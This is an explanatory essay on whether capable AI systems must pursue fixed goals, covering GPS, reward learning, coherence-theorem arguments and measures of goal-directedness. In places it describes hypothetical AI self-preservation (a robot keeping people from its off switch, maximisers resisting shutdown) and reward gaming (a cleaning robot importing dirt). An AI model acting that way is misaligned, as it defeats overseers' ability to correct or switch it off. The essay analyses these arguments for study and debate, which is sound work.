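# Must a problem-solving AI system be built around a fixed goal?

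## What does it mean to build an AI system around a goal?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as planning a route or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s, much of its theory has described these machines as pursuing goals. A *goal* here is an outcome that a system tends to bring about. For example, a chess program tends to bring about checkmate, and a thermostat tends to keep a room at 20 degrees. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about an outcome explains its behaviour, including how it responds to changed circumstances and obstacles. A *fixed goal* is a goal that stays the same while the system learns, reasons and meets new situations.

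Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI are based on the assumption that a capable system will have a goal and keep it. Whether that is true depends partly on what "having a goal" means, which varies with how the system is built. In some programs, the goal is a line of code. In others, the closest thing to a goal is a score that guides training, a sentence typed by a user, or a description that helps an observer predict what the system will do.

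### Agents, policies and utility functions

A system that acts is usually called an *agent*. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their AI textbook, define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition is deliberately loose and includes even a clock, as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig offer it as a tool for analysing systems and don't claim that the world divides neatly into agents and non-agents.

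Suppose a robot in a warehouse has to fetch a parcel. In the floor plan below, the robot starts at A, the parcel is at B, and # marks a wall.

```
. . . . B
. # . # #
. # . . .
. # # # .
A . . . .
```

The robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it drives at a wall. It can go up the left side and along the top, which takes eight moves, or along the bottom and back through the middle, which takes twelve. (The trip home works the same way, so it can be left aside.)

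A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For the robot, the state is the square it stands on, and a policy might assign a probability of 1 to "up" at A. The definition does not include a goal. Any system that responds to its surroundings, clever or stupid, has a policy.

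A goal only distinguishes situations in which the robot has reached the parcel from those in which it has not, which is often too crude. Suppose the short route runs through a wet corridor on the left, where the robot may skid and break down. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome to represent the system's preferences. Say that reaching the parcel is worth 100, less 1 for each move, and a breakdown is worth 0. The long route takes 12 moves, so it is worth 88 for certain. The short route takes 8, so it is worth 92 if the robot does not break down. With a 2% risk of breakdown, the short route is worth 0.98 × 92 on average, or about 90, and the robot should take it, but with a 10% risk the average falls to about 83 and the robot should take the long route. An agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility maximises *expected utility*.

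Someone, usually outside the machine, has to decide what counts as success. Russell and Norvig note that the goals in an agent's specification need not appear in the agent itself, since they may describe only the standard the designer will use to judge it. Their example is a calculator's square-root key, which performs very well without any explicit knowledge of that standard. The example is slightly awkward because their program stops only when the square of its answer is within a tiny margin of the number the user entered, which is very nearly the standard itself. But the distinction between a goal in the design and a goal in the machine still holds.

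### A program with a goal written into it

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is a very clear example of a program built around a goal. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) held that a problem exists when a problem solver wants some outcome but does not immediately know how to get it. They described every problem in terms of *objects*, such as chess positions or logical formulas, and *operators* that turn one object into another, such as legal moves or rules of inference.

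The main technique of GPS is *means-ends analysis*. Newell, Shaw and Simon introduce it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but the car will not start. It needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, the shop does not know that anyone needs one, and a telephone would fix that. GPS does the same with three types of goal, each of which calls on the others:

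1. To *transform* one object into another, GPS compares them. If they match, it has finished. If they differ, it sets up a goal of reducing the most important difference, and then a goal of transforming the result into the object it needs.
2. To *reduce a difference*, GPS looks in a table that links each kind of difference to the operators that affect it, and sets up a goal of applying one of them.
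3. To *apply an operator*, GPS checks whether the object has the form that the operator requires. If it does not, GPS sets up a goal of transforming it into that form, which leads back to step 1.

In one worked example, GPS starts from the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" and must derive "(Q or P) and R". GPS compares the two and finds R on the wrong side. Its table links differences of position to a rule that swaps the two halves, so it applies that rule. It then compares again and finds an "if–then" where there should be an "or". The first rule it tries to remove this difference works only on formulas that already contain an "or" or an "and", so GPS would have to remove the difference before it could apply the rule. GPS rejects that subgoal as no easier than its parent. The next rule in the table turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q". Another swap gives "Q or P", and the last comparison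 finds no difference. The derivation takes 16 goals, compared with 33 for a simple trigonometric identity.

In GPS, a goal is a record in the computer's memory that can be printed out. Nearly all of these records are short-lived, because GPS creates subgoals as it needs them and stops working on each one once it succeeds or fails. The top goal comes from whoever typed in the problem, and the next problem comes with a new one. The permanent part of the program consists of methods, which Newell, Shaw and Simon kept separate from any particular subject matter so that the same methods would work for both logic and trigonometry. GPS therefore has no outcome that it pursues from one problem to the next. Newell, Shaw and Simon also remark that no chess or checkers program had yet made essential use of breaking goals into easier goals.

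### Training in place of programming

Programmers wrote the rules of GPS by hand. The central part of most current AI systems is a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and training sets the weights. The designer chooses a *training objective*, the quantity that training adjusts the network to increase or reduce, such as its prediction error. *Gradient descent* does the adjusting. It works out, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

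θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L(θ) for the list of slopes and η for the step size. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times. Gradient descent keeps whatever weights lower the error, but it does not write the objective into the network. If the trained network pursues an outcome, that outcome is its *learned goal*, and it may differ from the training objective.

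In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a numerical score called a *reward*, and training adjusts its policy to collect more reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) mentions a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every time step until it escapes. Under the same scheme, the warehouse robot's short route earns a total of −8 and the long one −12. A common method is to run the robot through the maze many times with partly random moves, then adjust the weights to make the moves in better-than-average runs more probable.

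Sutton and Barto go further with what they call the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a number. The choice of number then matters a great deal. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose games. In Russell and Norvig's, a cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it removes does best by bringing in a load of dirt each morning. Sutton and Barto also treat the calculation of reward as part of the agent's environment, even when the hardware that performs it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

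A *language model*, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, goes through two main stages of training. In *pretraining*, it predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text reads "the robot picked up the parcel" and the model gave "parcel" a probability of 25%, the error is 1.39. At 50%, it would be 0.69. This objective depends only on the text, not on what happens in a warehouse or anywhere else. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers or carries out tasks and receives a score for them. The score may come from another network that imitates human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring output more probable.

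### Four robots for one maze

Someone who asks where a system's goal is might get any of six answers.

| Where the goal might be | In the warehouse | Is it there while the robot runs? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal state in a search program | A stored line, "stand on B" | Yes, and a programmer can read and edit it |
| A training objective | Prediction error on text | No, it does its work during training |
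| A reward signal | −1 for every move | Usually not, since designers can switch it off after training |
| An instruction in a prompt | "Go to the parcel" | Yes, as text, for as long as the model receives it |
| A state inside a trained network | Internal activity that tracks the parcel and steers the moves | Perhaps; someone has to look |
| An observer's description | "It is trying to reach the parcel" | Only in the observer's account of the robot |

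Suppose four designers each build a version of the warehouse robot. The first, the *planner*, has a map of the maze and the goal "stand on B" written into its program by its designer. It writes 0 on the parcel's square, 1 on the open squares next to that, 2 on the squares next to those, and so on until the robot's own square gets an 8. The robot then steps to a neighbouring square with a lower number until it arrives. If someone moves the parcel to the bottom right-hand corner and updates the map, the planner renumbers the maze and the robot drives four squares to the right. If a crate blocks the left-hand corridor, it takes the long way. Means-ends analysis in its simplest form would struggle on that route, because two squares below the parcel the robot has to turn away from it to get round a wall. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that the technique looks only one step ahead, so they gave GPS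 a second method that solves a simplified version of the problem first.

The *lookup table* has 17 entries, one for each open square except the parcel's, and each entry gives the move to make from that square. A designer can make the table by running the planner once from each square, recording the first move, and then deleting the planner. In the original maze the two robots behave identically, but with a crate in the corridor, the table-driven robot keeps driving at the crate. Russell and Norvig describe the same problem in a dung beetle, which goes through the motions of plugging its nest even if someone has taken away the ball of dung it was going to use. An observer may still find it useful to describe the robot as heading for the parcel, but no part of the table represents reaching the parcel. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, discusses a table of this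 sort for noughts and crosses. When a reader suggested that a goal must have gone into making the table, Shah agreed, and added that this goal need not be inside the AI system.

A table covering every position of the robot and parcel and every arrangement of walls on 25 squares would need 25 × 24 × 2²³ entries, about five billion, for a maze that a child can solve at a glance. Russell and Norvig put the figure for chess at around 35¹⁰⁰. The size of such tables is a large part of their case for goal-based agents. A goal-based agent can produce new behaviour when given a new destination, whereas a designer would have to replace a rule-follower's rules for every turn.

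The *trained network* takes the plan as input and outputs a move. The designer trains it by gradient descent with a reward of −1 per move, then switches the reward off, and the robot still drives to the parcel. No line of code shows how it chooses its moves. The weights may implement something like the planner's numbering, something like the table, or the rule "go up, then right", which earns just as much reward if the parcel is always in the top right-hand corner during training. Moving the parcel may distinguish these possibilities, but watching the robot in the original maze will not.

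The fourth robot runs on a *language model*. Its prompt contains the plan as text and an instruction to go to the parcel. A *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, passes each answer to the motors and sends back an updated plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested almost the same arrangement, without the motors. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse as the mazes got larger and had more walls. But rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model cannot have been following a habit like "go up, then right".

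Arghal and colleagues then added a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The instruction in the prompt therefore explains most of what the model did, though not all. Perhaps the model went for the key because keys are worth having in most of the stories and games that language models learn from. The researchers also found a rough map in the network's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the model's marker and the goal square. So the model's goal could be in at least two places, the prompt or whatever in the network turns the prompt into moves.

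### Three questions in one

The question of whether a problem-solving system must be built around a fixed goal contains several questions. One is whether a designer must *specify* a goal. The planner's designer did. But someone could fill in the lookup table by recording a human driver's moves, without writing down a goal, even if the driver had one in mind. Pretraining is similar on a vast scale, because its designers specify only the prediction of text that people wrote for their own purposes. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, disagree on the separate question of whether designers of powerful systems should specify goals for them.

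A finished system does not need to *contain* a goal to solve one small maze, as the 17-entry table shows. Harder problems may be different, because a table for them can need five billion entries. They require something much more compact that can still produce good moves in situations nobody listed in advance. Storing an outcome together with a method for reaching it is one compact way to do this, but it is much less clear that it is the only way.

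Another question is whether the goal must *stay fixed*. GPS gets a new goal with every problem, the planner's goal can be changed with a single edit, and the language model's can be changed with a new message. Each robot's destination has to stay the same long enough for the robot to reach it. That is a far weaker requirement than keeping a goal for years and through further training, which is closer to what the more alarming forecasts about AI describe. The answers to these questions can also differ for the same system. A designer may specify a goal and end up with a system that contains none, as with the table, and training may leave a goal in a network whose designer specified only a score.

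The answers matter because people attribute goals to systems to predict what they will do in new situations. Shah compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks its moves up in a table. They play exactly alike until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then plays the new game perfectly, while the other loses to almost anyone. The same reasoning lies behind a well-known worry about switching AI systems off. If a robot chooses actions by how well they serve the delivery of a parcel, and its model of the world includes its off switch, we can predict that it will tend to keep people away from the switch, because it can't deliver the parcel without power. We have no basis for that prediction if the robot looks its actions up in a table.

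Shah argues that how much to trust such a prediction depends on why the observer attributed a goal to the system. If the goal describes the system accurately, working out what would best achieve it will predict how the system behaves in new conditions. But if the observer knows so little about how the system works that the goal is only their best guess, predictions about extreme situations deserve much more doubt.

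## Do theorems about rational choice show that a capable system must have a goal?

If an observer's best guess about a system's goal deserves so little trust, a proof that any sufficiently capable system must have a goal would help. Since the late 2000s, some writers on AI risk have tried to get such a proof from theorems about rational choice. They most often cite a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

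### Four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are options with known probabilities of different outcomes, like a route with a 2% risk of breakdown. It has four axioms, which Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states formally. In plain words, they are:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the system either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
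- *Transitivity*: if the system likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the system prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some third thing to a gamble, at the same odds, between Y and that third thing.
- *Continuity*: if the system prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, and will keep Y when the risk is large enough.

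A system whose preferences satisfy all four axioms is *coherent*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a system is coherent if and only if someone can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Earlier, the warehouse robot's designer chose its utilities: 92 for a delivery by the short route, 88 for a delivery by the long route and 0 for a breakdown. The theorem instead derives utilities from the robot's choices alone. Suppose we assign 0 to a breakdown and 1 to a delivery by the short route. If the robot is coherent, there is some risk of breakdown on the short route at which it is indifferent between the two routes. If that risk is 4.3%, a delivery by the long route must have a utility of 0.957, which is 88 divided by 92. These numbers summarise the robot's choices and need not exist anywhere inside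 it.

### From money pumps to goals

The theorem doesn't imply that anything bad happens to a system that breaks the axioms. To argue that something bad does happen, people use hypothetical examples about trading. Suppose a trading program prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, as in an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). No set of numbers fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be both higher and lower than the quince's.

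Suppose the program will pay $1 for any swap it prefers and starts with an apple and $10. It pays $1 to swap the apple for a quince, $1 to swap the quince for a pear, and $1 to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and $7. The other trader can repeat the cycle, and after ten swaps the program has a quince and no money. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. They call a strategy *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect that the system cares about and worse in none.

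The AI researcher Steve Omohundro built an argument on such losses in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, later developed it. It goes roughly like this:

1. If a system's preferences break one of the axioms, a series of trades can cost it something it values and give it nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently capable system will not accept such losses.
3. Its preferences therefore satisfy the axioms, and it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
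4. A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals, so it will tend to gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

The idea behind the second step is that if people could see a superintelligent system wasting money, the system could see it too and would stop.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The trouble with the last step is that maximising utility, in the theorem's sense, is far too easy. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a very short proof. Take any policy at all, and let h stand for everything that has happened so far. Then define a utility function:

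U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no policy can score more, so this one maximises U. We could also score whole histories, giving 1 to the history the policy produces and 0 to every other, with the same result.

The lookup-table robot that keeps driving at a crate scores 100 over 100 steps, including the steps it spends pushing at the crate. A robot that turned round and fetched the parcel would score less, so by this standard the stuck robot maximises expected utility.

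Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can money-pump either one, and neither has a goal in any ordinary sense. Shah adds that the twitching robot could even be intelligent, if it contained an accurate model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this follows from facts about the people who build machines rather than from the axioms.

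The money pump can be explained away in the same way. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that a trader who goes round in a circle may value different fruit at different times. If the program most values a quince at noon, a pear at one o'clock and an apple at two, it has spent its $3 on getting the fruit it valued most at each time. Grace (2021) gives a more familiar example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked them.

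Having goals doesn't guarantee coherence either. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. This pattern, the Allais paradox, violates the independence axiom. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million has been replaced with an 89% chance of nothing on both sides. Under the axiom, that change should make no difference to the choice. Yet people who choose this way still pursue goals, such as finishing a marathon or running a company.

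### Counting only how things turn out

An obvious repair is to allow only utility functions that depend on the outcome, not on what the system did along the way. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this in a simple deterministic world where only the state at some final time has value.

Suppose the only thing that matters is the square where the warehouse robot ends up, and that the robot has plenty of time. With a crate in the left-hand corridor, the table-driven robot gets stuck below the crate if it starts at A. If it starts in the bottom right-hand corner, it reaches the parcel. It could have reached either square from either start. So it can only count as a maximiser if the square below the crate is worth exactly as much to it as the parcel's square. If we assume that the parcel is worth even slightly more, the robot is making a mistake. (A utility function that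 gives every square the same number would still excuse anything, so the repair has to exclude that as well.)

Requiring the utility function to be simple has a similar effect. Shah's function U contains a complete copy of the policy, so for the table-driven robot it is as long as the table, whereas the goal "stand on B" takes one line. Bales suggests that advanced systems may have fairly simple utility functions, either because these are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend towards simplicity. One of Bales's examples is a function that gives one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. A system that maximised this function would have a use for more computers and more running time, which is the kind of prediction the original argument was meant to support. Researchers who try to measure goal-directedness restrict the space of goals for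 much the same reason.

These restrictions don't come from the theorem, though. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have a utility function over snapshots of the world, and snapshots leave out things that people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. Training may provide a better reason for them. If a training environment scores only later outcomes, a network that pays $3 to get its own apple back will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will tend to remove the habit and any preference for the round trip itself. This argument is plausible, but it depends almost entirely on facts about how people train AI systems and very little on the axioms.

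### Pressure on systems that already have preferences

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others without ruling any out. Nor is a system coherent just because an observer can make up a utility function that fits its behaviour, since the preferences that produce the behaviour may still conflict. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still now, but we'd expect only the second to drive off later.

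In a more practical example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is probably worse than the $5 one. If the program has preferences for better memberships and for saving money, but weighs them differently from one offer to the next, then the program, or whoever maintains it, has a reason to make the weights consistent.

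Grace expects that corrections like this will usually make a system more goal-directed. A creature that is indifferent to trading blue balls for a red one at any rate from ten to fifteen will probably end up with a fixed rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to want some exact sequence of red and blue balls. With a fixed rate, it will waste less and so have more effect on the world.

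Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts lists several conditions that must hold before it changes a system. The system has to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are not written down anywhere. The likely loss has to be large enough to make the inconsistency worth fixing. The system also has to treat that loss as a reason to change its preferences, and be able to change them. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, but as Grace notes, they still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

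The argument also requires a system that already has preferences. Pressure towards coherence may turn a muddled set of preferences into a clear goal, but it can't affect a robot that only twitches. Grace likewise writes that it isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply at all to a creature with nothing like preferences. The argument is therefore a good one about what happens to goals once a system has some, but it doesn't explain where the first ones come from.

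### An egg, an album and a missing theorem

Thornley objects to the start of the argument. Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that any system that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none implies this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. The "Dutch book" results do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only the probabilities a system assigns to events, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, and they depend on assumptions about how a system will behave while it trades.

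A weaker claim still holds, which is roughly that a system acts like a maximiser of expected utility if it already has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. The argument that a capable system must have a goal therefore depends heavily on the assumption that its preferences are complete.

A system that has to choose between two options will choose one even if it neither prefers one nor values them equally, so completeness is not as harmless an assumption as it looks. Someone who doesn't mind which of two pots of ten dollar bills they get will prefer whichever pot has a dollar added to it. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same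 number, the extra dollar would settle the choice, and if they had different numbers, the person would already have preferred one.

Thornley then considers a money pump for such gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. Suppose a system owns the egg and a dollar:

1. A trader offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar. The system has no preference either way, so it may accept.
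2. The trader offers the egg, without the dollar, in exchange for the album. Again the system has no preference, so it may accept.

If the system accepts both offers, it has paid a dollar for nothing, but its preferences don't force it to accept both. Thornley proposes a rule that such a system should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, it can still swap the egg and the dollar for the album, but it must then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. It keeps the album, which it does not rank below what it had at the start.

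Thornley shows that a trader can't force the system to break either the rule or one of its preferences if the system's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan backwards from the last one. Such a system would see in advance where the trades were leading and take an earlier option instead. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, a loss may result from ignorance and doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with its preferences.

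A system like this has preferences, since it won't give up the egg and a dollar for the egg alone. It could be very capable and hard to cheat even though no single utility function describes it. Some researchers regard such gaps in preferences as useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines an AI assistant that has to learn what a person wants. The assistant has less incentive to defer to the person if it is too certain about what they want and knows that they are irrational.

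Maximising expected utility also may not protect a system from dominated choices. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory uses axioms about a system's preferences to derive both its probabilities and its utilities. Li (2026), in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, reports a proof, joint work with Jingni Yang, that these axioms usually leave a system indifferent between some pairs of acts even though one dominates the other. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) explores the same conflict.

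A simple case shows how this can happen. Imagine a random whole number, where each particular number has probability 0. (Savage's axioms allow this, though standard probability theory does not.) One bet pays nothing. Another pays 1/n units of utility if the number is n, so it always pays something. But the number has probability 1 of being above a thousand, so the second bet is worth less than a thousandth of a unit. The same reasoning applies to a million and to every larger number, so the bet's expected utility is 0, the same as the bet that pays nothing. The problem does not arise for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, so it probably matters little for real machines, and Li calls the implications for AI speculative. But it does weaken the idea that maximizing expected utility is just what you get when you stop making dominated choices.

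### Would a capable system avoid every loss?

Bales, a philosopher, examines the argument premise by premise and concludes that it fails, though in ways that suggest better arguments. Bales gives preferential gaps less weight than Thornley does as an objection to completeness. When predicting behaviour, Bales treats a preference as a disposition to choose, and suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if preferences are understood this way.

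Bales argues instead that a capable system could violate continuity. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The penny buys a lower risk, so paying it is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. Bales can imagine an advanced system behaving like this if, for example, it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

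Competition also may not remove exploitable preferences. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob form a majority for X over Y, Bob and Carol for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice for Z over X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular, like the fruit trader's. Companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets, presumably because few people can exploit the circular preferences or because voting has benefits that outweigh this disadvantage.

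People who get exploited are usually exploited by other means. Fraudsters lie to them, employers with more economic power underpay them, and investors who understand the stock market better take their money. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect a system from any of this. Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. A system that tracks 30 independent yes-or-no facts about a warehouse has to distinguish about a billion possible states, and calculating expected utility exactly over detailed descriptions of the world soon becomes impractical. Developers might protect a system better by teaching it about the stock market, for example, than by trying to make it fully coherent.

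Bales settles on a much weaker claim, which seems about right. The prospect of losses will probably push advanced systems towards behaving like maximisers of expected utility, mostly in situations that they often face and in which somebody might realistically exploit them. Even then, we couldn't predict what such a system would do without knowing something about its utility function, and we'd have to learn that from how people built and trained it.

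### Can a reward express every goal?

Reinforcement learning represents goals as numerical rewards, and according to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, every goal can be represented this way. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) credit the hypothesis with much of the field's success but warn against taking it for granted. They draw on work by Michael Bowling and colleagues, who established in 2023 exactly when the hypothesis holds.

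Bowling and colleagues interpret a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order as those preferences. Reinforcement learning usually uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward that captures the goal exists if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, called γ-temporal indifference. Roughly, if we add the same first step to two possible futures, the difference in value between them must stay the same, apart from a fixed discount γ for the delay.

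Each axiom excludes some goals that people might have. Completeness requires any two outcomes to be comparable, so a designer who thinks that happiness and justice are incomparable can't express that view in a reward. Because of independence, a reward also can't capture the preferences of someone who puts a special value on certainty, as people do in the Allais paradox. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that Markov rewards cannot express objectives that are risk-sensitive or combine several separate criteria.

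It is easy to construct a goal that breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose a patrol robot passes two junctions and can turn left or right at each. Its designer wants it to turn the same way at both, and doesn't care which way that is. The robot's state records which junction it is at, but not what it did before. Write L₁ and R₁ for the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ for the rewards at the second. Two left turns have to score more than a left and then a right:

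L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂, so L₂ > R₂

Two right turns have to score more than a right and then a left:

R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂, so R₂ > L₂

No numbers satisfy both conditions, so no Markov reward captures this goal, even though the instruction is simple. The designer can fix this by adding the robot's first turn to its state and rewarding a second turn that matches. The more of the past a state includes, the more goals a reward can express. But if the state includes the whole past, a reward can, like Shah's utility function, assign 1 to whatever the robot was going to do anyway.

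## How can goal-directedness be defined and measured from behaviour?

If "do whatever the robot was going to do anyway" counts as a goal, then every system pursues its goal perfectly and the term "goal-directed" is useless. A definition of goal-directedness therefore has to restrict what can be a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah wanted to count human well-being as a goal but not "follow this particular policy", and admitted having no theory of how to distinguish the two. Other researchers have suggested allowing only simple utility functions, or only goals that the system could express in its own concepts.

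People who write about AI risk usually expect four other things of a definition. Attributing a goal to a system should help us explain and predict what it does, and should help more when the system is more goal-directed. A goal-directed system should adapt when its surroundings change, as the warehouse planner does and the lookup table does not. It should take distant consequences into account. It should also be efficient, meaning that it wastes few moves, but it need not be especially good at reaching its goal, just as a weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one.

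The condition about distant consequences comes almost entirely from AI safety researchers, who worry about systems that make long-term plans. Psychologists and philosophers usually call a rat goal-directed even if it is only pressing a lever to get food now. The five conditions describe how people use the term, and one quantity may not satisfy them all. Someone who cares only about AI risk could instead look for a definition under which the arguments about risk hold.

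### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us to predict it. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a series of moves. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* chooses its moves to achieve a goal. If the two explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

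P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many specific hypotheses. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The roughly 280 trillion device hypotheses were rules that chose the next move from the last move and whatever was in the square ahead. There was one agent hypothesis for each balloon. Both kinds of hypothesis allowed for mistakes.

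The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under each explanation, the same kind of error that pretraining minimises in language models. The explanation with the lower number predicts the moves better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
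| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these results match what people would say. More surprisingly, the slow trip to the blue balloon favours the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1, while the direct trip to the magenta balloon favours it by only about 940 to 1. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so getting there was strong evidence of a goal, even with 30 wasted moves. The calculation measures how confident an observer should be that the system has a goal, not how efficiently the system pursues it.

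Orseau and colleagues let the agent hypotheses switch balloons, with a probability that shrinks as the trip goes on. Without this allowance, the figure for the agent explanation of the triangle that switched balloons rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device explanation becomes the better one. So a system can count as an agent without having a fixed goal, as long as it doesn't switch goals too often.

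The four balloons allow only a very short list of goals. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues propose including every computable device and every computable goal, and giving a description that is *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The problem is that a device description can contain a planner, since "work out the best route to the magenta balloon and take it" is itself a rule that links inputs to outputs. The device description will therefore never be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count an agent hypothesis's planning time, so nearly everything might then look like an agent, and they have to add an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

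Orseau and colleagues' approach doesn't require a system to plan. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. They think the intentional description suits this network because "it wants to win" takes one line, while describing it as a device means listing an enormous number of weights. By the same reasoning, a big enough lookup table is also an agent.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

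*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent only if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so may mistake a lucky fit for a goal. Their method also struggles with very simple choices, because nobody can shorten the description of a single move to the left or right.

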